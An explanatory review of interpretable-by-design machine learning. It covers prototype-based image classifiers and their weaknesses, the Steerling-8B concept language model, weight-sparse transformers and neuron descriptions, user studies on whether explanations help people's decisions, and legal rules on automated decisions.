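Vision transformers have brought a small gain in accuracy. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) reports 85.8% accuracy on birds for ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, and 87.8% for the paper's own model. That model reaches its figure partly by using the background. A coastal scene, for example, makes a cardinal less likely.

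*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that several transformer versions leave out projection, usually because omitting it improves accuracy. Their prototypes then no longer equal any part of a training image, so a crop shown beside the prediction only approximately illustrates the prototype. PIP-Net also has no projection, and shows the ten training patches that respond most strongly to each prototype.

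Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPAL* that ProtoPNet is hard to train because its prototypes have to follow a feature space that keeps changing. OPAL reserves a few fixed axes of that space for each class instead of learning prototypes, and trains the encoder to align parts of a bird with its species' axes. As in PIP-Net, a softmax across the axes at each location means that a stronger response on one axis weakens the others. The network keeps the strongest response on each axis and picks the class whose axes best match the overall pattern.

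OPAL trains in one stage, without clustering or separation terms. Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than the same convolutional networks without prototypes, and the best results among interpretable models on most of five image collections. But because OPAL's prototypes are axes rather than training examples, its explanation marks regions of the new image without a stored patch to compare them with. This makes it closer to a heat map than to a "this looks like that" explanation.

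### Similar to the network, different to people

A prototype explanation is useful only if patches that are close in the network's internal space also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that patches close together in that space can look different to people, and that patches that look alike can be far apart in it.

They first added noise to bird photographs, too faint for a person to notice, to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach better than its head, although the network still named the right species. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs and counted a success if at least one match moved, which is a lenient standard. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another.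 Such noise doesn't occur by accident, but the results show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance.

The second experiment is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEG files and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen when data come from two sources. The networks reached 80% to 82% accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same pattern, but only 45% to 50% on the original test photographs. They had evidently learned to use the traces of compression. In the published examples, removing the compression greatly lowered the similarity scores, although the photographs looked almost the same to a person.

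The explanations did not reveal this, because a crop of a compressed head looks like an ordinary head. Prototypes can expose a visible shortcut, as when a ProtoTree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, which is usually photographed against sky or water.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on images with adversarial noise cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, to 56% and 59%. Compressing a random half of the images during training kept accuracy on the original photographs much higher, at 76% to 78%, and made the similarity scores more stable, though not completely.

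### The box around the bird's head

To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of the enlarged scores. This assumes that each location in the grid depends only on the pixels beneath it. Carmichael and colleagues point out that in most of the encoders researchers had used, every location depends on the entire image. Even in the encoder with the lowest average, a location depended on about 70% of the image.

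Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the box that marks its match in the image. They took the best-matching prototype for each bird photograph, left the pixels inside its box untouched, and changed the pixels outside to lower its score. In ProtoPNet, the score fell by 23.7% on average, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

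Their remedy changes the training in two ways. The program runs each image a second time with everything outside a prototype's box masked, and penalises any change in that prototype's scores. It also covers random rectangles of the images with grey or noise. The table shows the results before and after the remedy. The change in the box's position is 0% if the box doesn't move and 100% if the old and new boxes don't overlap.

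| Network | Fall in prototype's score | Change in box position | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 24.0% → 8.5% | 76.4% → 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 31.8% → 30.0% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 27.7% → 20.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 16.0% → 9.0% | 81.6% → 82.6% |

The remedy works well for ProtoPNet but hardly helps ProtoPool. TesNet, which compares a patch with a prototype by projection instead of distance, was already fairly robust without it. Much of the benefit comes from the random rectangles, which alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. The extra pass adds about 40% to the training time. The figures are for the best of ten settings. They cover only the changes that the attack found, so they don't rule out influence from pixels outside the box.

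Guaranteeing that the displayed region contains every pixel used in a comparison requires a different encoder. PixPNet, a prototype network by Carmichael and colleagues, limits how much of the image each location can depend on, as BagNets do. A separate algorithm calculates this region exactly so that the explanation can display it. Carmichael and colleagues report accuracy competitive with other prototype networks. OPAL is newer, but it finds its regions by rescaling grid positions to the size of the photograph. Carretero and colleagues call the resulting patch the exact evidence for the prediction, but this is true only if the encoder's output at that location doesn't depend on pixels outside the patch.

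### Prototypes that doctors can constrain

Hoffmann and colleagues consider these flaws more serious in medicine, because people notice a mismatched bird's head more easily than a mismatched patch of tissue. One response is to let experts decide which parts of an image a prototype may use. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) mention a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms whose loss includes experts' detailed annotations, in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. For example, if a radiologist has outlined the edge of a lesion, such a loss can penalise a prototype that matches strongly outside the outline. The annotations take experts' time, and they constrain where a prototype matches more directly than which features it responds to there. The network may still use pixels outside the outline, for the reasons Carmichael and colleagues give.

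Experts can also correct a network after training. Nauta and colleagues applied PIP-Net to medical images to find shortcuts and remove them by switching off individual prototypes. If a prototype responds to text printed on an X-ray, a developer can set its weights to zero so that the text no longer affects any score through that prototype. Correcting an ordinary network is harder because its evidence is spread over many unnamed features. Switching off prototypes works only for shortcuts that someone can recognise in the patches, so it would not have helped with the compressed bird photographs.

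A patch may also be too small a unit for a diagnosis. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, distinguishes prototypes that represent part of a scan from those that represent a whole patient, and uses "case-based" only for the second kind. A doctor who wants to know how a similar patient's disease looked overall needs the whole case, but ProtoPNet and its successors mostly show fragments. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes BRAIxProtoPNet++, which adds a second network for the whole image and trains the prototype network to learn from it. This improves classification, but the prototypes still represent patches.

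## Language models trained to be interpretable

Prototype networks and most of the other designs so far choose one label from a fixed list. A language model that writes text chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and almost any subject can affect that choice. Even the B-cos language models have so far only been classifiers.

A model that writes text needs a very long list of concepts in its concept layer. CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck language model from 2025, used short lists that ChatGPT wrote separately for each dataset. For news articles, its concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, consider such lists far too narrow for general text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts. They work for Guide Labs, which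 offers the model through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

### Labelling a trillion words

Nobody could label that much training text by hand, so other models did most of the work:

1. A program cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them 150 to 256 tokens long.
2. A language model gave each passage 10 to 15 short tags.
3. A clustering program sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" belong in one group.
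4. The researchers dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups. A language model named the others and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,000 concepts.
5. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and labelled 11 billion passages.

The smaller network's labels were less accurate than the original tags. A language model rated the relevance of both from 1 to 5, and the tags averaged 3.6 while the network's labels averaged 2.9. Madsen and colleagues counted a rating of 2 as a success, although it means only that the concept is minimally present.

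They also asked people to judge the words most typical of a concept's passages. In 55% of responses, people said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they said the words were incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people gave the pipeline's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but wrong concepts. These ratings show that the names suit the text, but not whether the model's internal variables respond to what their names describe.

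### Three sums for every word

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the position where it is most confident. For each position, its layers compute a list of numbers, h, called the final state. An ordinary model multiplies h by a list of weights W_y to get the logit of token y. Steerling-8B first splits the state into three parts:

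h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the vectors of the named concepts, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y.

Suppose the concept "songbird identification" has a score of 0.8 and its vector would add 2.5 to the logit of "warbler" at full strength. The concept then adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to that logit. In the later stages of training, the researchers limited each position to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts so that a person could read the list.

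The three sums always add up to the logit, because the residual is by definition the remainder. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the names fit, and the training loss has to bring this about:

L = L_words + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ L_indep.

- L_words penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- L_concept compares the concept scores with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the program computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − ∏_t (1 − k_t), where k_t is the concept's score at token t. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.84.
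- L_rec trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. This shrinks the residual.
- L_indep penalises correlation between k and u, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model relies on it less. To limit leakage, the training program often replaces the predicted concept scores with the true labels. It phases this out during mid-training, a shorter second stage, because labels are not available when the model is in use. From then on, the word-prediction loss can again lead the model to encode extra information in the scores.

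### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much the logit changes when someone changes a variable.
3. **Validity:** the change is of a kind that the model encountered in training.
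4. **Interpretation:** each variable's description fits what the variable encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

In the last step of Steerling-8B, nativeness and agreement follow from the arithmetic. If "songbird identification" contributes 2.0 to a logit, setting its score to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the logit by exactly 2.0. Validity is one reason for building the model around masks. A program estimates how much an input word mattered by comparing the word with a mask, which the model processed throughout its training. An ordinary language model has no trained symbol for a missing word.

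Interpretation and coverage both need to be measured. For interpretation, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector favours, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. This check can miss leakage, in which a variable carries information that its name doesn't cover, even though its contribution to the logit is still exact.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five conditions requires the whole model to be readable. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the layers that turn text into a final state, and the concept scores don't explain how those layers work. A user can learn that "songbird identification" favoured the word "warbler", but not how the model arrived at a high score for that concept.

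### How much the named concepts explain

Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 0.876 after mid-training. This is the combined size of the named and unnamed parts of the logit divided by the combined size of all three parts, averaged over many predictions.

Suppose the named concepts add 3.1 to a logit, the unnamed ones add 1.4, and the residual adds 0.6. Concepts then account for 88% of the total of 5.1, but the named ones account for only 61%. With a total concept share of 0.876, the named share could be larger or smaller than that.

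The measure also ignores signs. If the named part is +4.0, the unnamed part is −4.0 and the residual is 0.6, the concept contribution is 93%, even though the two concept parts cancel and the logit equals the residual.

Madsen and colleagues also tried a smaller model without a residual. Its concept contribution was 100% by construction, but it lost so much capability that they kept the residual in the final design and accepted slightly less than full coverage. In a version trained further to follow instructions, the concept contribution rose to 0.893. However, the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts also rose, from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes it harder to tell which kind of concept a contribution comes from.

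### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concepts reduce performance by training two kinds of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in masked tokens, each with and without a concept module. They trained each version with four amounts of computation, using four to six model sizes for each amount. They then found the best size for each amount and fitted a curve in which the loss is proportional to C^a, where C is the amount of computation. From a second curve, they estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data.

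| Kind of model | Exponent a, without → with concepts | Floor without concepts (90% interval) | Floor with concepts (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 → −0.070 | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Masked | −0.053 → −0.072 | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

They conclude that a concept module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that the performance penalty does not grow with scale. But a fixed shift in an exponent makes the ratio of the losses change with scale. With exponents of −0.060 and −0.070, the ratio changes by about 7% for every thousandfold increase in computation, in favour of the models with concepts. If the curves held indefinitely, these models would eventually outperform ordinary ones.

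Madsen and colleagues don't expect that. They attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models, in which the concept module is far too large, making up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters. These models perform unusually badly, which makes the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. This also makes it hard to tell how much of the loss in performance would remain in a large model. The results cover only four levels of computing power and have wide intervals, so they are consistent with a small loss but don't establish one.

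The curve for models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for a much larger model, but it does not show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same training.

The runs better support another claim, that larger training runs don't make these models harder to interpret. All four of the researchers' interpretability measures improved with more computation. Larger models detected the labelled concepts better, while training on more text mainly improved the match between concept vectors and names.

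On standard tests, Steerling-8B has been compared only with other developers' models of similar size from 2023 to 2025. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
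| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about six points below the average of the other models, and the instruction version about twelve. The other models had 2 to 16 times as much computation for training, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone. Part of the gap comes from a mistake in the training schedule. Late in the first stage, the program masked up to 80% of the text, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training raised it from 30% to 46%.

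### Steering with concept vectors

A user can also steer Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the internal state at several layers. To steer away from a concept, the researchers lower only the logits of words that the concept makes more likely. When they instead subtracted the vector for academic publishing from the output, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely, because their weights pointed the opposite way from the vector.

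At first, steering often failed. About a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength, because the model had not encountered added vectors in training. The researchers then added vectors during mid-training and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for using words typical of it. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The harmonic mean of the two ratings rose from 1.02 to 1.15. This made steering roughly as effective as describing the concept in the prompt, which had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

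The exact arithmetic of the last step doesn't apply to this kind of steering, because the added vector passes through further layers before it reaches the concept module. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how unpredictable the effect of such layers can be in ordinary language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one. These results conflict with many researchers' assumption that a direction in a model's internal space stands for a concept, that a longer vector means more of it, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

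Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments don't show that a typical concept vector behaves this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and Steerling-8B had some training in responding to its own vectors. But steering it towards several concepts at once involves adding their vectors, which failed in Hewitt's second experiment. Success with single concepts at one strength is therefore weak evidence that steering will work with combinations or at other strengths.

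### Setting most weights to zero

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers address how a model gets from text to output, which Steerling-8B leaves unexplained, though they are much smaller models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, each training step ends by keeping the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and setting the rest to zero. The share kept shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

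The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A search program finds the circuit for each task, the part of the network that carries it out, by learning which nodes it can switch off. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. The search minimises the errors on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average value over the training text.

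The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. Circuit size, which differs 16-fold between ordinary and sparse models, is the number of nonzero weights between a circuit's nodes.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it makes the matching closing mark a more likely prediction.

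Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, which supports the explanation more strongly than a match with familiar behaviour would. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

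These examples show the method at its best, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The channels in the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who didn't already know the task would find the circuit hard to trace.

### The price of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect to close it. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls this "a terrible cost" and describes having to train new models as a downside they accept in return for very clean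 circuits.

Researchers have begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with simple translators between the two models' internal values. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged.

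Researchers still dispute whether the circuits are faithful. Switching off a circuit's nodes badly damages performance on its task, which shows that the circuit matters. But holding all the other nodes at their average values is a lenient test of whether they are irrelevant. A stricter test gives each of them values from unrelated texts and checks whether the model can still do the task. OpenAI's researchers found this test much harder to pass and acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits misrepresent the model's actual computation.

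Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test single weights on ordinary text, so they don't have to choose a task in advance. In OpenAI's model, they examined a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights had separate roles, for example for numbers with one, two or three digits. They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most of their descriptions concern a single token. A weight whose role depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would count as uninterpretable in this test.

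### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Whether these designs are worth their drawbacks depends on how hard ordinary models are to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire think that researchers have overestimated this difficulty. They studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model not trained to be interpretable.

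Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each text raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report the compatible result that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

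Automated agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because few random passages mention a neuron's topic, such as Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could reverse. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

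This weakens the case for retraining a model just to find out what its neurons respond to. It is consistent with the finding that very few single weights in ordinary models have a reliable description, because a neuron combines many weights. Training can still make a model's computation easier to follow, which later descriptions can't do. In Steerling-8B, it is known where the concepts enter the calculation of the output. In a weight-sparse model, a person can follow the few connections between one neuron and the next, whereas even a well-described neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of connections.

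## Which formats people can use

A readable circuit or list of concepts is useful only if it helps someone do something with the model. Experiments with people test this using three kinds of task. In simulation, participants predict the model's output. In error detection, they judge whether the output is wrong. In decision tasks, they give their own answer with the model's help, and researchers count how often they are right.

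An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. A bird watcher who learns that a model labels every yellow bird with a black crown a Kentucky warbler can predict those labels without knowing which are wrong. Noticing errors does not always improve decisions either. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 birds correctly. Someone who accepts every label gets 80 right. If an explanation helps this person correct ten wrong labels but also leads them to reject ten correct ones, they still get 80 right.

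### Predicting the model's output

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied what makes rule sets hard to use. They invented rules about which foods or medicines suit aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The rule sets had up to ten lines, and some defined new concepts that later lines used. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 met the criteria for the analysis, mainly by passing practice questions.

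Each extra line added about one second to the time participants needed for a correct answer, and each extra concept added about six. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules used named concepts than when they spelled out the conditions each time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Shortening a rule by defining a new term can therefore make it slower to use, although this may not apply to terms the reader already knows, as a bird watcher would know "black crown".

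*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment in which people understood separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists, where a rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

Whether rules are easier to use than weights depends on the data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the outputs of small neural networks that rated wines or classified mushrooms. The explanations were decision trees, weighted sums or both. Weights helped most with wine, where the effects of the features roughly add up, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where they don't. Participants found it harder to apply rules from memory than to read them off the screen. They were also worse at finding a change that would alter the output than at predicting the output, so a system should probably work out such changes for its users.

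In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues kept the model's predictions the same and varied only how they presented it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features, and only some of them could see its weights. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting its output, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none.

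An exact explanation can also be hard to use. A BagNet chooses the class whose heat map has the highest total. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants who saw the maps for four classes picked the BagNet's choice 50% of the time when its prediction was correct and 30% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. With GradCAM, a post-hoc method, the figures were 69% and 54%. People can't add up shades of colour by eye, so printing the totals beside the BagNet maps would solve this problem.

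### Noticing errors

Showing people a model's weights can make them less likely to correct its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a model that added $350,000 to an apartment's price for each bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this estimate than those who could not.

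The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they told participants in a later experiment that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The four experiments had 3,800 participants, but the main result concerns one extreme apartment. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how closely people followed the model.

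Kim and colleagues compared heat maps and prototypes in 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct class. The researchers hid the names of the species, so participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds. Its last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

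| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Chose the correct class from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, they chose the correct class only 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet.

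The ranking of the methods is less certain. Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype explanations, for instance by having participants make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks work. But showing the scores might not have helped much, because ProtoTree's scores barely correlated (0.06) with participants' own ratings of how similar the patches looked.

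### Making better decisions

On average, adding explanations to predictions has improved people's decisions only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Predictions with explanations raised people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with predictions alone. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 0.09 gain would mean one or two more correct decisions in every hundred.

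Even this gain may be too high an estimate, because it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The average gain was 0.11 for explanations that score or highlight features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for descriptions of what would change the prediction. The differences between these types were not significant. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the results may not apply to models that are interpretable by design.

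*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested built-in explanations with 705 people. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. Some participants worked without the model. Others saw the model's label, the label with six concepts, or concepts they could also change.

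On the emails, participants working alone were right 76% of the time, those with the label 81%, and those with either version of the concepts 83%. The differences among the three kinds of help were not significant. Concepts seemed to help when the model was wrong. On those emails, participants who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. That difference was barely significant, and each participant saw only two such emails.

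Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that showing concepts helps people more than showing the label alone only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people change them. The last condition is the least certain, because participants chose whether to change anything, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The researchers also excluded 38% of the people recruited for the bird task, mainly for inattention, and Haag counts exclusions above 10% as a possible source of bias.

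People use such controls to see how a model responds as well as to correct its errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), nearly 75% of the changes that lay people made to an accurate model were experiments of this kind. Experts corrected errors about as often as they experimented, but reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

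Explanations can make people follow advice more often without improving their decisions. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked 45 healthy people to choose insulin doses for an imaginary patient with the help of a system that was wrong a third of the time. Some participants saw a rule explaining the advice, some saw two similar past cases, and the rest saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a model's predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation written by a language model than when they were shown alone, but accuracy did not change significantly.

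### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written justification, or with both.

Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, participants who had only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The model produced its diagnosis first and then generated text to fit it, in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on, so a wrong diagnosis could come with a convincing argument.

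Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Explanations helped when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In these cases, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with advice alone. In the other cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A doctor using such a system can't tell which kind of case they are seeing, so a hospital couldn't expect the 6.3-point gain across all cases.

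There is less evidence from clinicians about prototypes. According to *Deep Prototype Learning*, only one study has tested whether clinicians make better decisions with prototype explanations of medical images. In that study, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound scans. The explanations made the clinicians more confident, but some did worse with the explanations than without them.

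### Why preference and trust are poor substitutes

Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked written justifications best and heat maps least. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Popularity was a poor guide to choosing a format, because written justifications also made people worst at resisting wrong advice.

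People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In another experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, rules helped participants identify which factor had decided the system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules had a stronger sense that they understood the system than those who saw no explanation. Across all participants, this sense of understanding did not correlate with how well they predicted the advice.

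Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answers ranged from 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses to 10.9 for high-risk ones. Participants valued explanations this much even though the explanations had hardly helped them recognise wrong predictions.

Trust is a useful measure only if people trust a model's right answers more than its wrong ones, and an average trust rating for the model can't show whether they do.

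### Why the results conflict

One reason is that explanations can help only if they add something people don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments with text. In the first, people had to recognise deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the second, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could already tell from reading it. This fits Bogani and colleagues' finding that concepts help with tasks that seem difficult.

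The quality of the explanations also accounts for part of the conflict, as the X-ray study shows. The role of expertise is less clear, because the clinicians and the online participants had different tasks and saw different explanations. The differences in their results may not be due to expertise.

Researchers also compare explanations with different baselines. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing the model's probability for its answer. A study that compares explanations with the answer alone may find a benefit that showing the probability would also have provided. The same paper cites a survey that attributes the inconsistent results mainly to differences in method.

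### Explanations required by law

Some laws also regulate the form of an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice applied this rule in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that providing a complex formula is not enough. The person must get a concise and intelligible account of how the system used their data, and the court suggested stating how different data would have changed the result. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they reject an applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low,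 and the reasons must be ones that counted in the decision. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

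## The cost to predictive performance

A lender that has to give reasons for its decisions can use a model that is interpretable by design, or use a black-box model and explain its predictions afterwards. The choice depends partly on how much less accurate the interpretable model is, which researchers have disputed for years.

### A chart without data

When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it published a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as interpretability rises. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) included a similar chart, which it called tentative. It said that complex models are not always more accurate, but that when complexity does improve accuracy, a loss of interpretability had so far seemed unavoidable. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), complex models can be expected to be more accurate when the true relationship is complex, the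 data cover it widely, and there are enough data points.

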